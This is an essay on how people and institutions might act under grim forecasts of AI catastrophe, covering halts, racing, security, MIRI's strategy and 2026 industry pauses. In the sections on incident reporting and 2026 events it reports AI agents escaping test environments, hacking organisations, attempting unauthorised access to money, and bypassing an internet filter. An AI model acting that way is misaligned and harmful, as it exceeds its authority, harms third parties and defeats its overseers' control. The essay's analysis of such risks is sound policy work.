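A planner could still use AI to list policies, look for flaws in them and build models of their effects. But people have to decide beforehand what evidence would justify trusting an AI's advice, and who would check it. They also have to decide what to do if the advice is to stop building AI, or if dangerous systems arrive before trustworthy AI advisers do. Leaving these decisions until 2028 would mean making them in a hurry, perhaps with help from the AI systems in question.

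### Preparing for an opportunity nobody foresees

Someone who distrusts every current plan may prefer to build up skills, money and friendships, and wait for a chance to use them. Anna Salamon's *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022) makes the best case for this. Salamon, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, had met people who put parts of their normal lives on hold because they saw AI as an emergency.

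She thinks the right response depends partly on how long the emergency will last. Skipping sleep may help someone who has five hours to solve a problem, but not someone who has a year. It also depends on whether people know what to do. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage may be right to work long hours at a mind-numbing job. When people don't know how to solve the problem, she thinks they should usually protect their general abilities, even if time is short, because those abilities are more likely to help than whatever they would get by sacrificing them.

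Salamon puts AI in the second group, mainly because she thinks nobody has an accurate picture of how to make it safe. She was also unsure about timing, and wouldn't have been surprised if the most dangerous period had been a couple of years away or more than thirty. She therefore wants people to build up things like honesty, scientific knowledge and practice at finishing projects together. She still supports obvious alignment experiments, as long as people can do them without burning out.

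In the comments, she warned that claims of an emergency can spread because they frighten people into passing them on, whether or not they are true. People also make worse decisions when rushed. She suggested treating messages of the form "X is an emergency, so you must do Y" with some of the caution you would give to a request for money. This advice is useful to anyone who reads a high p(doom) alongside an appeal to support a particular campaign or company, because the proposed action may be useless even if the risk is real.

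Her own experience is an example of another harm from haste. Around 2016 she wanted a child but decided to wait, partly because she thought AI might arrive soon and that she could help make it safe. She later had what she describes as a kind of depression and found it hard to care about anything. She thinks the decision contributed, though we can't tell from one person's experience how common the problem is.

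Rob Bensinger liked the post but replied that many people probably need nearly the opposite advice, because they ask too little of themselves and could achieve more by using their time strategically. Both could be right, since a burned-out researcher needs different advice from someone who has spent five years "building skills".

Salamon's argument is also a better reason to avoid exhaustion than to put off planning. If the main problem is that people understand the situation poorly, some of them should be trying to understand it better, and comparing policies is one way to do that. Her list of useful resources is so broad that almost any worthwhile activity could count as preparation. Anyone who relies on her argument should at least write down what kind of opportunity they are preparing for and when they will check whether it has come.

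### Giving up

Giving up can be reasonable for a person who can't noticeably change the risk. She may do better to spend her time with her family, like the patient whose treatments don't work. But a high p(doom) alone isn't enough reason to give up. In the three-policy example, even if catastrophe were certain under present policies, continuing them would lose 100 units, compared with 63 for safeguards and 35 for a halt.

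People may also give up because they are frightened. In the 1990s the communication researcher Kim Witte developed a model of how people respond to warnings. *Assessment of Local Public Health Workers' Willingness to Respond to Pandemic Influenza* explains that people first judge whether a danger is serious and likely to affect them. If it isn't, they ignore the message. If it is, they ask whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. If they decide that it wouldn't work or that they couldn't do it, they deal with their fear through denial or avoidance instead of acting on the danger.

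This model suggests that a high p(doom) without a feasible plan could do harm, but the evidence is less clear. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-old dispute in which critics say frightening messages make people defensive and seldom work. According to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015), the largest review at the time found that such messages generally worked, and worked better when they also told people how to avoid the danger. The review combined 248 samples, with more than 27,000 people in total, from experiments carried out between 1962 and 2014. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said there were "no identifiable circumstances" in which frightening messages backfired.

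More fear may add little when people are already worried. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* describes an experiment in which about 370 people read either more threatening or less threatening articles about Covid-19. The two groups scored almost the same on a measure of their intention to take precautions (57.99 for the more threatening articles and 58.12 for the less threatening ones). But they also felt almost equally threatened (16.86 against 16.53), so the experiment was a weak test of whether more fear changes people's intentions.

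Climate change is more like AI because one person can't solve it either. Frantz et al. (2024) found that messages didn't easily change people's views of the threat or of what they could do about it, and that changing those views didn't reliably make people more willing to act. In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025) tested 17 approaches on 7,624 participants. Some stressed that people's actions make a difference, but the ones that most increased sharing of news articles stressed the issue's social relevance.

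A few studies have tested messages about AI itself. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarises an Oxford master's dissertation in which 1,200 Americans read a frightening, hopeful or mixed article about AI risk, or were in a control group. The frightening article raised the share who called the existential risk extremely high from 2% to 9%, and increased support for a six-month pause the most. All three articles increased support for regulation, with no significant difference between them. Believing that regulation would work seemed to matter more for that support than fear did, which fits Witte's model. The student warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and because she used only one article of each kind, something other than tone may explain the results.

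More recently, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reported three experiments, with 10,800 people in all, on whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present problems. They did not test whether it makes people give up. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), from an advocacy group, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising them. It suggests that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and find it hard to relate to a danger unconnected to their own lives.

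*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* comes closest to studying people who are already convinced that the risk is high. Before hearing Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, 57% of the 89 people surveyed put the risk at 40% or more. After the talk, the average estimate was 56.9%, up from 50.5%, and the share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority was 85%, up from 73%. Among people with little prior knowledge, 60% raised their estimates, compared with 22% of those who had read or heard a great deal and none of the ten self-described experts. There was no control group, Soares was a co-author, and the survey didn't cover what people did afterwards.

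None of these experiments followed people who had believed in a high risk for years to see whether they gave up. Most measured what people thought or intended immediately after a single message. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how to warn newcomers than about why a researcher with a p(doom) of 90% stops planning. She may have stopped because she looked for a workable response and didn't find one, in which case a more hopeful tone won't help her.

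Witte's two questions about the response are still useful here. In the three-policy example, telling people that the risk is 80% under present policies and 16% with a halt gives them a response that would work. But no individual can halt AI development, so the message could still leave people feeling helpless unless it also included something they could do themselves.

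## Actions that remain worth taking under a grim forecast

Individuals can't halt AI development, but they can choose what to work on, campaign for or refuse to do. Companies and governments have more options, and a grim forecast makes only some of them more attractive. Better security is worth having at almost any level of risk, while a long international halt is justified only if the risk is high. Racing to build advanced AI first becomes a worse option as the risk rises. Other actions, such as training inspectors, achieve little by themselves but make it possible to halt development later.

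The table shows how much each kind of action would gain compared with continuing as before, in the units of the three-policy example. Suppose better security loses 0.1 units and removes a tenth of the risk. An immediate halt again loses 15 units and removes 80% of the risk, and racing again cuts the risk of misuse by 10 points but raises the accident risk by half. In the last row, a government gives up 2 units to prepare for a halt, learns how high the risk is, and halts only if that is worthwhile. Halting then loses another 12 units and removes 70% of the risk.

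| Action | Gain if the risk is 2% | 20% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better security | 0.1 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Immediate halt | −13.4 | 1 | 33 |
| Racing | 9 | 0 | −20 |
| Preparing for a halt | −2 | 0 | 28 |

If the risk were either 2% or 60%, preparing would be better than halting at once unless the 60% figure had at least a 70% chance of being right. This assumes the government learns the risk in time.

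### Security, incident reports and outside evaluation

Better security makes it harder to steal a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, argue that theft gives more people access to dangerous AI and increases the number of frontier developers, which makes a coordinated pause harder. Security helps only if it is strong enough before the models become worth stealing, and Barnett and Scher doubt that companies can keep out foreign governments by then. Since companies want to protect their weights from ordinary thieves anyway, security nearly passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test of being helpful even if the risk is negligible.

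Incident reporting lets one developer learn from another's accident. When OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its models had escaped onto the internet, Anthropic checked whether its own had done the same. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that several Claude models had hacked into three organisations from supposedly sealed-off environments, starting as early as April. One had tried to access money without permission. Reporting only works if developers notice incidents and are willing to disclose them. OpenAI's models were loose for several days before OpenAI noticed, and Anthropic might not have looked if OpenAI had kept quiet.

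Outside evaluators have less reason than the developer to play down what they find. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators need access to the developer's records, and someone with authority has to act on the results. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported in September that AI companies were discussing auditing each other. The companies would understand the systems better than most outsiders, but they may prefer to go easy on each other.

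### A long international halt

A halt would give researchers time to learn how to control advanced AI before anyone builds it. It would have to cover everyone capable of building dangerous systems, and inspectors would have to be able to detect violations. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed a version that stops dangerous advances but lets people keep using current, safe AI. This would make a halt less burdensome. If it reduced the burden in the three-policy example from 15 units to 10, a halt would be better than safeguards at any risk above 17.5%, rather than 30%.

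Arms-control treaties are the closest precedents for a global halt on AI. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points out that the START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before tensions over Ukraine undid them, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Barnett and Scher think making AI safe could take decades of research. If so, a halt as short as the Iran deal would achieve little by itself.

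### Racing to build it first

The case for racing is that a careful country could build superintelligence before its rivals and use the advantage to stop more dangerous projects. Barnett and Scher list seven things that a US government project would have to get right:

- keep its lead over other countries
- keep the technology from terrorists
- avoid war
- overcome any hardware or software limits
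- avoid building a misaligned system
- turn its lead in AI into a decisive advantage
- prevent a power grab at home

If each step had an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole project would have about a 21% chance. If p(doom) is high because of misalignment, the fifth step is much less likely to succeed. Barnett and Scher think it hardly matters which country wins, because a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it.

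MIRI's history shows how the value of racing to build AI depends on the estimated risk of catastrophe. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky then decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 MIRI was working on how to make such systems safe.

### Preparing to stop

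Barnett and Scher call the technical, legal and institutional means of shutting down dangerous AI projects worldwide an "Off Switch". Governments can build one without first agreeing on the risk or committing to a halt. It is useful only if it is ready before a crisis and someone is then willing to use it. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that an authoritarian government might abuse it, and suggest putting several countries in charge of enforcement.

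Developing equipment to check what happens inside another country's data centres is worthwhile even under a grim forecast. Alexander says the equipment would take one or two years to get ready, so if two governments agreed on a slowdown tomorrow, they would have to wait at least a year before they could verify it properly. He has recommended grants for organisations developing the equipment.

Preparation also includes having people who know what to ask for. Alexander cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what comes next. MIRI's team published its draft agreement about ten months before the heads of AI companies began publicly discussing a slowdown. This shows a small group can have a proposal ready in time, though governments may still ignore it.

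### How MIRI chose its strategy

Between about 2006 and 2012, MIRI mainly tried to build communities concerned with existential risk. It then turned to the theory of intelligent agents, and in 2017 it shifted toward more engineering-heavy research. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this engineering-heavy research had "largely failed". MIRI spent the next two years looking for something better, and in 2023 it put policy and public communication ahead of research.

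MIRI gave two reasons in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. The first was that it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. The second was that it had become more hopeful about governments. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide moratorium was the most-read page on *TIME*'s website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum by asking everyone for their p(doom).

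MIRI's forecast was grim both before and after it changed strategy. It made the change because it had revised its view of which efforts might work. It still thought policy work "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the aim as an agreement between governments to hold back frontier AI "for a very long time". If governments weren't ready for that, MIRI wanted them to build an off switch.

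Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed in a footnote to the update, writing that research was what MIRI did best in the medium and long term. She wanted more technical work on safety standards, and expected to achieve more over the next one to three years by persuading company decision-makers than by hoping for substantial regulation. Her disagreement was about MIRI's strengths and the speed of politics, and she could have held the same view with almost any high estimate of risk.

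A reader also doubted that we could learn much about the problem from MIRI's failure, since perhaps only 10 to 20 people had tried an original approach, and many of them made similar assumptions. Physicists once spent decades searching for an ether that didn't exist, until Einstein dropped the assumption behind the search. The reader wanted more people to look for new approaches, and worried that the move towards policy would discourage them.

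### Comparing four scenarios

In 2025, Barnett and Scher compared a halt with three other ways governments might respond to advanced AI. Under a "light-touch" approach, private companies carry on much as they do now. In a US national project, the government races to build superintelligence. In the third, countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. The table gives their ratings for four dangers.

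| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements, based mainly on their general descriptions of the scenarios. The ratings describe the risk if countries carry out a halt, and leave out the chance that countries try to agree on one and fail. Barnett and Scher do list the difficulty of carrying out a halt as a drawback, and concede that a halt isn't a complete strategy, because humanity would still have to decide how to use the extra time.

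*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* concludes from the comparison that a halt depends on the fewest conditions and could succeed in several ways. That is a good reason to prefer a halt if the conditions are about equally hard to meet. But a plan with a single condition that has a 5% chance of being met is worse than a plan with seven conditions that each have an 80% chance.

### What would prove MIRI wrong

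Barnett and Scher name the assumptions that, if wrong, would change their plans. The most important are that countries can agree on a long halt and enforce it. They also assume that alignment is hard, that dangerous AI is years or decades away rather than centuries, and that defences will often fail against weapons developed with AI.

These assumptions suggest what evidence to look for. A long halt would lose most of its purpose if researchers learned to reliably shape the goals of much more capable systems. If somebody could train a dangerous model on a few ordinary computers, a halt might be just as desirable but impossible to enforce. In the comments on the 2024 update, someone replying for MIRI said they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" if they expected a solution to alignment in time.

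Evidence of that kind may be hard to recognise. One reader feared that MIRI would lose credibility if alignment seemed to progress over the next few years, even if the progress wasn't real. The reply was that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less on other subjects if it turns out to be wrong.

MIRI still favoured a halt in late 2026. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) mentions an article in The Hill that urged the US government to lead in coordinating one. In the autumn MIRI published a memo arguing that AI agents will probably soon be able to sustain themselves outside human control, so that a company or government couldn't simply shut them down. Another memo, updated on 13 October, collects statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures in support of global AI governance. These statements are relevant to whether a halt is politically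 possible, but a country can welcome cooperation in general and still refuse to let in inspectors.

### A halt or many partial measures

In his reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill argued that the world should pursue many measures that each help a little. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* had taken a similar view in 2023. It recommended alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful and commercially successful AI projects, and information security, and argued that this was about as much of a plan as anyone needed for the time being.

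Different estimates of p(doom) don't by themselves explain the dispute, though MacAskill's is 1–40% and Yudkowsky's and Soares's are much higher. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of an effective halt by 5 percentage points, and the halt would remove 80% of the risk. The campaign then removes 4% of the risk on average, whatever the risk is. At every level of p(doom), partial measures would reduce the risk more than the campaign if the same effort spent on them removed 5% of it, and less if it removed only 2%.

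The size of the risk matters once we count the loss from a halt. If the campaign has a 5% chance of causing a halt that loses 15 units, its expected loss is 0.75 units. At a baseline risk of p, the campaign gains 4p − 0.75 units, while partial measures that remove 2% of the risk gain 2p, ignoring the measures' own downsides. The campaign is better only if the risk is above 37.5%, which is near the top of MacAskill's range. If partial measures remove 4% or more, the campaign is worse at every level of risk.

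The dispute is therefore mainly about how well partial measures work and whether a halt is politically possible. MacAskill thinks many partial measures are easy to carry out. Both sides can support stronger security and better monitoring, which would also help governments enforce a halt. They are more likely to disagree about helping a careful company succeed. The *Playbook* acknowledges that many people worried about existential risk think such projects do more harm than good.

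### Plans for different amounts of political will

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorted plans by how much political will they require. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, uses a similar set of lettered plans, which *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* summarises. The table also lists who would have to cooperate.

| Plan | What happens | Who has to cooperate |
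|---|---|---|
| S | Countries shut down advanced AI development | The major powers, for a long time |
| A | The United States and China slow down together | Both governments |
| B | The United States sabotages its rivals to gain time | The US government |
| C | The leading developer uses up its lead to be more careful | That developer |
| D | Developers race to superintelligence | Nobody |

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, which would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the scenario, the United States and China first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They then track down an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. From the early 2030s they jointly raise the permitted level of AI capabilities, then pause when AI systems are about as able as the best human experts. They keep these systems in secure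 data centres, where they have them work on alignment under close watch.

Alexander explains why the group doesn't recommend waiting longer. The deal might collapse, as arms-control treaties have. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips could gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than ten years. Better chips and methods would gradually make dangerous AI possible on equipment too small to find. A long delay would also leave humanity exposed to other threats, such as engineered pandemics, that AI might help prevent.

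Soares calls *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a good future that he has seen, but he doubts that Plan A would work. He thinks people and AI systems working together on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers, and that people would be unlikely to listen if the honest answer were to stop. He still sees some hope in trying, because the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S. He and the AI Futures Project agree that the danger is severe, but disagree about whether ten years of closely watched AI research would be enough and whether a shutdown could last.

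Other critics dispute the size of the risk. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario implausible because he doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Those who say the United States or China would never sign an agreement are questioning its political feasibility, and some of them may think the risk is high.

Greenblatt doesn't expect Plan A to happen, but thinks something like it is worth pushing for. He considers the plan fairly robust, because verification and strong transparency would help a lot even if governments did the rest badly. But a failed negotiation could leave both countries more suspicious than before.

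### What companies and governments did in 2026

In 2026, AI companies mostly showed restraint after incidents or worrying test results, rather than after new estimates of p(doom). OpenAI's two-week training pause came after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks after finding that its models had hacked into other organisations. It described these steps in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

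The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, signed by more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, also asked for the option of a slowdown. The Future of Life Institute's 1 August newsletter listed both the letter and OpenAI's incident, but this doesn't show that the incident prompted people to sign.

Hubinger's estimate and Coxon's resignation from Anthropic both helped drive the debate in September. *One resignation turned the embers* argues that a researcher quitting over safety would normally have attracted little attention, but that Coxon resigned when tensions were already high. Days later, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for other companies.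 ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to do the same. The timing suggests that public alarm may have played a part, but the incidents had already given Amodei reason to write.

OpenAI's next pause had a clearer cause. On 20 September an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*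 (2026).

On 29 September six AI companies signed an accord with the White House. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord followed both the incidents and the public argument about extinction, so it is hard to tell which did more to bring it about. The accord is voluntary, so a company could abandon it when compliance became expensive. The United States and China also agreed that month to begin a dialogue on AI, which could help prepare for a treaty but doesn't restrict anyone yet.

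Incidents may have had more effect than estimates because companies can learn from them what to fix. After an escape from a test environment, engineers can look for the fault that allowed it, but a p(doom) of 10% doesn't help them decide which system to switch off. Relying on incidents works only as long as people notice and survive them. The pauses were also far from a global halt, since each company decided for itself when to stop and restart.

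### Why a grim forecast doesn't justify desperate acts

Violence against a researcher or a company would be very unlikely to stop AI development, because many companies in several countries are working on it. It would also make governments less willing to listen to people who warn about the danger. Both objections hold even if someone expects everyone to die and feels that normal rules no longer apply. Sabotage by a state is risky too. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of war as high in the scenario where countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage.

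Deceit also damages the trust that nearly every useful plan requires. Other developers benefit from incident reports only if the reports are honest, and a government that catches campaigners exaggerating one danger may ignore their next warning. MIRI treats candour as a good default, partly because it wants people to understand the reasons for its policies.

The main objection is that if humanity is otherwise lost, any increase in the chance of survival would justify any act. It rests on the earlier mistake of rounding a small chance of survival down to zero. Suppose a violent scheme did have a one-in-100,000 chance of saving humanity, and peaceful efforts towards a treaty had a 3% chance. If the scheme lowered the chance that those efforts succeed from 3% to just 2.97%, it would reduce the chance of survival by 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times what it added.

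People are also bad judges of their own desperate ideas. Fear, anger and a wish to matter can make a reckless plan look necessary. Suppose 1,000 people consider a harmful act, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. On average ten of them would go ahead, and the chance that nobody would is less than one in 20,000. A firm rule against such acts protects people from the few who misjudge, including those who feel certain.

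Moral limits also apply, and they don't depend on this arithmetic. Most people think a surgeon must not kill one patient and use his organs to save five others, even if nobody would find out. Some philosophers allow exceptions when enough lives are at stake, and extinction would kill billions. But even on that view, a person would need very strong evidence that the act would work and that nothing less harmful would do. A scheme with a one-in-100,000 chance of working meets neither condition.

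None of this rules out determined action. Yudkowsky calls for an agreement "with actual teeth", meaning a treaty that governments enforce, not force by private individuals. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes a gathering of PauseAI, a campaign group committed to nonviolence that wants a treaty between the United States and China to halt frontier AI. Its members made signs, trained in lobbying, met politicians and protested.

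### Personal choices

A person also has to decide how much of her life to arrange around the forecast. That depends partly on when a catastrophe might come, which p(doom) alone leaves out. Suppose two people both put the risk at 50%, but one spreads it evenly over the next ten years and the other over the next hundred. The table shows the chance each person gives of reaching three different dates without a catastrophe.

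| Date | Danger within 10 years | Danger within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| End of a five-year degree | 75% | 97.5% |
| A newborn child's 18th birthday | 50% | 91% |
| Retirement in 30 years | 50% | 85% |

The first person has more reason to choose work that could help within a year or two. A long degree could leave her qualified only after the important decisions have been made, even if no catastrophe has happened by then. The second has more time to train. Someone looking for a suitable job could use Barnett and Scher's list of about 400 research questions, which marks those best suited to governments or AI developers and those that can wait. In an autumn 2023 poll of MIRI researchers, the median estimate of the time until human-level AI was nine years, but one researcher estimated 52. People at the same organisation could therefore reasonably make different career choices.

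The first person might save less for retirement than the second, but if she saved nothing she would have a 50% chance of reaching old age without money. The hope that AI will make everyone rich is a poor substitute for a pension. In *AI 2040*, the US government pays each person $25,000 in 2033 and the equivalent of $1.6 million in 2035, but Alexander calls this part of the scenario a "pleasant fantasy". Savings can also help before retirement, by letting someone leave a job she thinks is making the danger worse.

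Having children can be worthwhile even if catastrophe may come soon. Bloom became a father while expecting a catastrophe within a decade or two. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, he says he can't promise his daughter that she will reach adolescence. His wife wrote to her that they could at least offer "a house filled with love". They evidently think a good childhood is worth having even if it might be cut short. Others may find the uncertainty too painful, and people who expect the danger much later have less reason to base the decision on it.

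Bloom divides good things into those we can enjoy now and those we prepare for later. He thinks a high risk shifts the balance a little towards the present, but that the right balance depends mostly on what each person needs to flourish. He recommends sleep, hobbies and time with family, partly because people who neglect them do worse work. He also agrees with another writer that playful thinking can achieve things that urgent thinking can't. Salamon's advice about emergencies also applies, since someone can put off a holiday until after a vote next month but not for ten years.
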